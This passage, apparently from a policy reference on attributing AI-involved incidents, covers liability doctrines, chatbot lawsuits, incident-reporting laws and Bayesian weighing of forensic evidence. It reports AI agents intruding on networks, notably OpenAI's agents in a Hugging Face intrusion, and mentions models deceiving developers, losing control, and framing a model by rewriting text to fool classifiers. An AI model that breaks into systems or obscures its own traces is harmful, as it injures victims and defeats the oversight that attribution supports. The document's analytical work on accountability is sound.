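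The best argument for shared liability is that AI companies decide what records to keep. DES makers could do little about records lost decades earlier, but an AI company can keep logs and use them to clear itself. Without some form of shared liability, a company may be better off if nobody can trace its outputs. New York's version of the rule would weaken the incentive to keep logs, because the state's highest court made DES companies pay even if they could prove they had not made the pills in question.

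The arguments against market-share liability are stronger in most AI incidents. The DES companies all made the same drug with the same alleged danger, while AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards. A company that had spent heavily on preventing voice fraud would still pay according to its sales. Market share is also a poor measure of how often criminals use a model, especially an open-weight model that people download for free. A claimant would also have to show that every company's model was defective, as well as capable of making the recording. Pennsylvania's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to lead paint in 1997, partly because the products were not interchangeable.

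The rule would fit better if several hosting companies ran identical copies of one defective open-weight model and nobody could tell which company had served the harmful request. It is unnecessary when an attacker is known to have used two models together, as in the attacks on Mexican government bodies. The claimant then knows the sources and has to show what each contributed.

### Lawsuits over chatbot conversations

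Parties to lawsuits over chatbots often don't dispute which model was involved, because the user was logged in to a branded product that saved the conversation. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They had his conversations with ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o, and alleged that it had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI did not dispute that its model had written the replies, but denied that they caused his death. It said that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

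The court therefore has to decide whether the product's design was a substantial factor in the death. Under California law, a substantial factor must contribute more than remotely or trivially, and ordinarily the harm must be one that would not have happened without it. The conversations show what the model wrote, but not what Adam would have done without it. Evidence about the model's version and settings still matters because the family's claims concern the safeguards OpenAI chose.

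Claimants may lack the full record of a user's conversations even when nobody disputes which model was involved. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself, and in December 2025 her estate sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. He had posted some of them online, but the estate alleged that OpenAI had refused to provide the rest. The estate needed the full record to show how the conversations had affected him.

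Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm.

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. An operator can defeat this test by spreading an attack over interchangeable agents, because removing any one agent might not have prevented the harm. Fire cases raise a similar problem. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone, many courts hold the person responsible for each fire liable because each fire was a substantial factor in the damage. When one operator runs all the agents, a claimant can avoid the problem by treating them as a single cause.

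### Incident reports

Regulators may learn of an incident long before a court does. Three laws require AI companies to report certain incidents:

| Law | Deadline | Required contents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model |
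| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Much the same, including the date, why the incident qualifies and a short description |
| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The article gives no list, and a first report may be incomplete |

None of these laws sets a standard of proof for attribution. California and New York require a developer to describe the incident but not to explain how it knows that its model was responsible. Article 73 comes closest, because it requires a company to report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The article doesn't define that phrase, but a low threshold makes sense for an early warning, which a company can correct later. Before informing the authorities,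 the company also may not change the system in ways that could affect an investigation.

A voluntary EU code for the most capable general-purpose models asks companies that sign it to name the model involved in a serious incident and describe the material that shows its involvement. This would be much more useful to an investigator than a short description.

The laws also cover fewer incidents than their names suggest. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other provisions cover catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase the risk of it. The Hugging Face intrusion would not clearly qualify. California also keeps the reports out of its public records, so outside investigators can't use them. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement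 of the AI Act began in August 2026. However, Article 73 is unlikely to produce many reports before December 2027, when the main requirements for the high-risk systems it covers take effect.

All three laws depend mainly on a company knowing that its own system was involved. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion until a week after the attack ended, so the laws' deadlines would not have helped before then. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead requires makers of digital products to report attacks even if they don't know who attacked them. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), since September they have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Regulators could compare these reports with those from AI developers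 and look for shared credentials, accounts or hostnames, but the product makers' reports go to cybersecurity agencies and the AI developers' reports go to AI regulators.

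## Combining evidence into a level of confidence

Before a court can apply any standard of proof, someone has to work out how strong the evidence is as a whole. An investigator may have a style match, a server name and a company's statement, none of which is enough alone. Bayes' rule provides a way to combine them and shows how easily investigators can overestimate their total strength.

### A worked example

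In a hypothetical case, an AI agent breaks into a charity's network and leaves a long note on one of its servers. Investigators narrow the source to twenty models and, with no other evidence, treat them as equally likely. The odds that one of them, model A, wrote the note are therefore 1 to 19.

They run the note through a style classifier, which names A for 90% of A's texts and for 5% of other models' texts. It names A. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18, and the new odds are:

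1/19 × 18 = 18/19

If each of the twenty models wrote one note, the classifier would on average name A correctly 0.9 times and wrongly 0.95 times (19 × 5%). The probability that A wrote the note is therefore about 49%, so the note is still slightly more likely to have come from another model.

The investigators then find the name of a server belonging to A's developer in the charity's connection logs. Suppose the name would certainly appear if A was the source, and would appear by coincidence one time in 100 if it wasn't. The ratio for this evidence is then 100. If the evidence is independent of the style match, it raises the odds to 1,800 to 19, a probability of about 99%.

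But an attacker could have planted the name. If the investigators think there is a 10% chance that the name would appear even if another model was the source, its likelihood ratio is at most 10. The probability then falls to about 90%, and the chance of error rises from one in 100 to nearly one in ten.

### How the list of candidates changes the answer

With 100 equally likely models instead of twenty, the classifier's result would give A a probability of only 15%. Adding the server name, at its original ratio of 100, would raise that to 95%. With the 30,000 or more possible models that Cebrian and colleagues counted, both pieces of evidence together would give about 6%. They estimated that this number could double in as little as 0.28 years (about three and a half months) if people fine-tune models on several datasets, and each doubling would roughly halve the starting odds.

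Investigators shouldn't treat all 30,000 as equally likely. They have to judge which models an attacker could and would have used, and those judgements affect the likelihood ratio as well as the starting odds. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, write the ratio in a form that makes this clear:

LR = P(E | A) / [w₁P(E | 1) + w₂P(E | 2) + …]

E is the evidence, 1, 2 and so on are the alternatives to A, and each w is the probability that the corresponding alternative was the source, given that A was not. The denominator is therefore a weighted average over all the alternatives.

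Suppose someone has fine-tuned a copy of A, and the classifier also attributes 90% of the copy's texts to A. If the investigators add the copy as a twenty-first candidate, initially as likely as each of the others, the ratio for the same classifier falls from 18 to 9.7 and the probability for A from 49% to 33%. If they initially think the copy is as likely as all the other alternatives to A combined, the ratio is only 1.9.

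### Forgery and double counting

As with a watermark, the chance that the server name was forged limits how much it can prove. Evidence that the attacker had no way to plant the name can raise that limit, but better matching can't.

The 90% figure also assumed that a forger would plant the name but leave the note alone. Someone who wanted to frame A might rewrite the note too, so that it resembled A's writing. Yuan and colleagues built a rewriting tool that made classifiers attribute text to the chosen model about 60% of the time. If the forger used an equally good tool, the two pieces of evidence together would have a ratio of about 15, not 180, and the probability for A would be about 44%. Before multiplying the ratios, investigators should therefore ask whether one person could have faked all the evidence.

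Honest mistakes can also affect several pieces of evidence at once. Suppose the agent left a second note and the classifier names A again. Multiplying 18 by 18 would give a probability of 94%. The correct rule is:

LR(both) = LR(first) × P(second | first, A) / P(second | first, not A)

If an unfamiliar prompt caused an error on the first note, it would probably cause one on the second. Suppose that, after naming A for the first note, the classifier has a 95% chance of naming A for the second if A wrote both, and an 80% chance if another model wrote both. The second result then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and the probability rises from 49% to 53%.

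### How forensic scientists report the weight of evidence

Forensic scientists have dealt with these problems for decades. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes has a guideline from 2015 that covers every kind of forensic evidence. In it, ENFSI tells experts to report a likelihood ratio, a phrase that corresponds to one, or both. It gives this scale as an illustration:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first claim over the alternative |
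|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2–10 | Weak |
| 10–100 | Moderate |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

The expert must work out the likelihood ratio before choosing the phrase that describes it. Laboratories may divide their verbal scales into different steps, but each laboratory must use the same scale for DNA as for glass.

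These phrases describe the evidence, so they can't replace a statement of confidence in the conclusion. The classifier's ratio of 18 is "moderate" support for model A, although A is probably not the source on that evidence alone. The combined ratio of 1,800 is "strong" support, but the probability that A is the source is 99% with twenty equally likely candidates and 6% with 30,000.

The guideline also requires experts to state the alternative they considered. If they can't formulate one, they must say they are not reporting the value of the findings. They should choose an alternative because it matters in the case, not because it produces a large ratio. In an AI case, comparing model A with a human writer might give an enormous ratio but wouldn't help to decide between model A and model B.

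Before they examine the evidence, experts should also estimate how probable each possible result would be. If they already know the result, the guideline suggests asking a colleague who doesn't to make the estimate. Before searching the logs, the charity's investigators could write down the chance of finding the server name under each explanation.

In one of the guideline's examples, a man accused of assault has the victim's DNA on his hands and says it came from ordinary social contact. Nobody disputes whose DNA it is, so a huge ratio on that point could mislead the court about the assault. Similarly, in the haulage case, even a ratio of a billion on which model wrote the emails would not be evidence that the dentist used the key.

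### Validation under realistic conditions

A likelihood ratio is only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate it. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed forensic methods that compare features, such as fingerprints, hair and bite marks. It distinguished foundational validity, meaning that studies have shown a method to be reliable, from validity as applied, meaning that an examiner has used the method reliably in the case.

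PCAST had good reason to insist on testing. When the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under a microscope, it found that 11% of the matched pairs came from different people. A later review found that FBI examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the trials it examined where hair evidence had counted against the defendant.

Investigators can't learn a method's error rate from their past cases, because they seldom find out whether their conclusions were correct. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases, counting only the one known mistake. The FBI's own studies suggest a rate of about one in several hundred. Security companies face the same problem. ESET's mistake about PromptLock was discovered, but few of the industry's other mistakes will be.

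Test samples also have to resemble the evidence in real cases. For AI models, that means including short texts, edited texts, unfamiliar prompts and sources missing from the list of candidates. PCAST adds that researchers should fix the design of a study in advance, hide the correct answers from the examiners and publish their data. Several groups should get similar results, and people with no stake in the outcome should run or oversee the studies. A developer's tests of its own watermark detector would not meet the last condition.

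If a classifier makes no false matches in 100 independent tests, its true false-match rate could still be as high as 3%, using PCAST's 95% confidence bound. If its hit rate is 90%, a cautious investigator would then use a likelihood ratio of 30 (90% divided by 3%). With no false matches in only ten tests, the false-match rate could be as high as 26%, and the ratio would be 3.5.

The error rate should also exclude inconclusive results. PCAST imagines a method that gives 990 inconclusive results and ten false matches in 1,000 tests. Its error rate across all the tests is 1%, but every conclusive result is wrong. A classifier that usually returns "unknown" could have a misleadingly low error rate for the same reason.

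The international standard ISO 21043-4 (ISO, 2025) covers the interpretation of evidence in all forensic disciplines, including both opinions based on human judgement and those based on statistical models. In *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025) recommend meeting the standard by using likelihood ratios from methods validated under casework conditions.

The standard also allows conclusions of complete certainty, which Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026) criticise in *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*. Such a conclusion depends on the examiner's judgement that the findings would be impossible under any alternative. That judgement is particularly hard to defend for a language model's text, because almost any other model could have written the same words.

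### Whether to put numbers on a single event

Researchers can measure how often a classifier errs, but they cannot measure the chance that somebody would frame model A for this particular break-in, so the 10% in the example is a judgement. Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US standards agency NIST, object to experts presenting such judgements to a court as though they were measurements. They argue that people can use Bayes' rule to update their own beliefs with their own likelihood ratios, but that the rule does not justify a juror adopting an expert's ratio.

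They would accept a ratio that came with a thorough account of its uncertainty. The expert would set out the assumptions, decide what makes a set of them reasonable, and report the range of ratios that the reasonable sets produce. Stricter criteria would give a narrower range.

*A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, 2018) replies that jurors are free to accept, reject or adapt the expert's figure after the expert has explained it and the other side has cross-examined. It also rejects the idea that likelihood ratios are only for fields with plenty of data. An expert who gives an opinion in words still has to consider how probable the findings are under each explanation, and the ratio's order of magnitude matters more than its exact value. ENFSI likewise allows personal probabilities if the expert can justify them and discloses what they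 are based on.

Gittelson and colleagues are right that leaving out the number doesn't remove the judgement. Someone who says the server name "strongly suggests" model A has also assumed something about forgery, and readers can't see what. But Lund and Iyer's demand for a range is especially important with AI models, because the alternatives are so uncertain. In the example, if the name has a 1% chance of appearing wrongly, the probability for A is 99%. At 10% it is 90%, and at 30% it is 76%. Reporting only the 90% figure would hide how much it depends on a guess about that chance.

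### What each kind of evidence can support

Investigators will often lack the data for a calculation and will have to state their confidence in words. The two tables below are this reference's own synthesis, not an agreed standard. They use the confidence levels in the US guide to attributing cyberattacks, where "high" means no reasonable alternative remains. The first table gives the highest level that each kind of evidence can normally support alone, assuming it is genuine and relevant to the incident. A dash means the evidence reveals little or nothing.

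| Evidence | AI took part | Model family | Version | Developer | Deployer | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered tools and prompts | High | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Style of text or code | Moderate | Low | Low | Low | – | – |
| Test questions to a live endpoint | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low | – |
| Replay with the original weights, prompt and seed | High | High | High | High | – | – |
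| Watermark | Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate | – | – |
| Signed content record | High | Moderate | Moderate | High | – | – |
| Provider's logs, open to outside inspection | High | High | Moderate | High | Moderate | Low |
| Records of victims and other companies | Moderate | Low | – | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Recovered tools can show beyond reasonable doubt that AI took part because investigators have the system itself, as Google did with exploit_agent. A replay can identify the version because, given enough text, token-by-token comparison distinguishes a model even from a compressed copy of itself. A signed record can establish the developer because only someone with the private key could have signed it, although investigators must rule out a stolen key. The record often names only a product, which may use several models. A provider's logs are rated highly because an attacker normally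 can't alter them, but they identify only the account used, which may have been stolen.

No single kind of evidence supports high confidence about the deployer or the person. The second table shows what each claim would need.

| Claim | Low confidence | Moderate confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI took part | Tidy comments or unusual speed | Many sensible recoveries from unexpected errors | Malware that calls a model, as with PromptLock, or a recovered harness |
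| Model family | A style match or a name in the code | A name in the code and a recorded connection to the provider | The text or commands from the scene in the provider's logs |
| Version | The model's description of itself | The provider's own label for the session | A replay on preserved weights, or a hardware-signed record containing their hash |
| Developer | Usernames or style | A watermark, or several outside traces, as on the German wiki | Matching records from victim and developer, as in the Hugging Face case |
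| Deployer | A key found in malware | Account records that fit the attack | Account records, plus evidence against a stolen key; or an admission that fits outside traces, as with the German wiki |
| Person | Language or working hours | Accounts linked to the person, as in the Park complaint | Session files on the person's own device that match the provider's logs, with other users ruled out |

The standard for attributing an incident to a person is deliberately demanding. Session files on a seized laptop show what the laptop did, and matching logs make it unlikely that somebody planted the files afterwards, but investigators still need evidence of who was using the laptop.

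An investigator should report a separate level of confidence for each claim. A result such as "high confidence that AI took part, moderate confidence in the developer's identity, no finding on the person's identity" is useful. Averaging the three into "moderate confidence in the attribution" would lose most of that information, including that the person has not been identified.

### Open-weight models

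With an open-weight model, investigators can sometimes be highly confident about which model was used and know almost nothing about who used it. Suppose a replay proves that an open-weight model wrote an extortion email, and 50,000 people have downloaded that model. The replay's likelihood ratio for one suspect against the other 49,999 is 1, so all the evidence against the suspect has to come from other sources, such as payments, rented servers or files on a seized machine.

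Investigators should still try to find out where the model ran before giving up on provider records, in case the attacker rented it from a hosting service.

### Several models in one operation

The worked example assumed that only one of the twenty models was responsible. When an operation uses two models, "model A did it" and "model B did it" can both be true of different parts of the operation, so the probabilities for the twenty models no longer have to add up to 100%. ENFSI requires the two claims being compared to exclude each other, so investigators should ask which model wrote each script or sent each command.

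Suppose they recover 100 scripts, and the classifier from the example names A for 70 of them. If A wrote a share x of the scripts, the expected share is:

0.90x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.70

This gives x = 0.76, so A probably wrote about 76 of the scripts and something else wrote about 24. The calculation doesn't show which 24, and it fails if the classifier's error rates differ for this kind of script. The number of scripts may not matter much. If A wrote 76 harmless utilities and B wrote the program that broke in, B's part is more important.

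### A developer as the only witness

Sometimes nearly all the evidence comes from the developer. A likelihood ratio can help here too, because the strength of a developer's statement as evidence depends on how likely the developer would be to make it if it were false.

Suppose the developer of model A would admit its involvement half the time if A was the source, and one time in 1,000 if it wasn't. An admission then has a ratio of 500 and raises the 49% from the style match to 99.8%. If the developer denies involvement whenever it doesn't admit it, a denial has a ratio of only about 0.5 and lowers the 49% to 32%. These numbers are invented, but admissions against a company's interest usually deserve much more weight than denials.

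The weight given to an admission against a developer's interest doesn't carry over to the other claims in the same statement. OpenAI's admission that its agents attacked Hugging Face was damaging to the company, but its finding that an unreleased prototype did most of the harm was less so. Anthropic's claim that a Chinese state group had misused Claude brought the company some bad publicity, but also some credit for catching the attackers. The weight of each claim should depend on the developer's interest in making it.

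Ten newspapers reporting a developer's statement add no evidence beyond the statement itself. *AI Hacking Incidents* is useful here because it counts independent publishers, and most of its incidents have only one. A record that the developer didn't control can add far more than another article. Without such a record or access to the logs, outsiders should rarely have more than moderate confidence in a claim that benefits the developer.

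### Comparing the remedies

Giving outsiders access to logs would help most when a hosted model caused the harm and only the developer has the evidence. Inspectors could check the model version and the account, and look for sessions the company had missed. They would need to run their own searches rather than rely on transcripts the company selected, as METR's team largely had to do with OpenAI. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, which could be reduced by limiting searches to particular accounts and dates. Access can't help when an attacker ran an open-weight model on their own hardware, and it can't recover logs that the provider has deleted.

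An independent investigator could also help a victim who doesn't know which company to ask, by taking the phishing emails or the list of times and sending the same search request to every large provider. Davis and colleagues at RAND proposed such a body for cyberattacks, without government members, and compared it with organisations like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They argue that its credibility would depend on strong evidence, technical skill, a record of accuracy, a reputation for objectivity and an open method with independent review. A new body would have no record of accuracy, so its early findings would need especially full evidence.

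An AI investigator would need legal powers, or agreements that companies signed before an incident, so that developers could not refuse its requests. It should also not depend on one developer for funding or tools. METR's team, by contrast, analysed OpenAI's transcripts with OpenAI's own models.

An agreed form of reporting would be the cheapest remedy and could begin without a new law or institution. For each claim, a report would give:

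- the evidence, who supplied it and who could have altered it
- the alternatives that the investigators considered, and why they rejected them
- the error rate of any test, and how closely the test conditions resembled the case
- the likelihood and the confidence level, stated separately, with a definition of each level
- what new information would change the conclusion

ENFSI already requires some of this, including the competing claims and a warning that new information may change the assessment. In such a report, Anthropic would have had to give its reasons for blaming a Chinese state group when it announced the 2025 espionage campaign. This kind of report would also work for open-weight models, where there may be no logs to inspect.

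Agreed reporting produces no new evidence. A company could fill in every heading and still leave out awkward records without anyone outside knowing. Agreed reporting is still the best place to start, but for incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, access to logs would add more. An independent investigator makes most sense if it can use that access, because otherwise it would often have little more evidence than the public.
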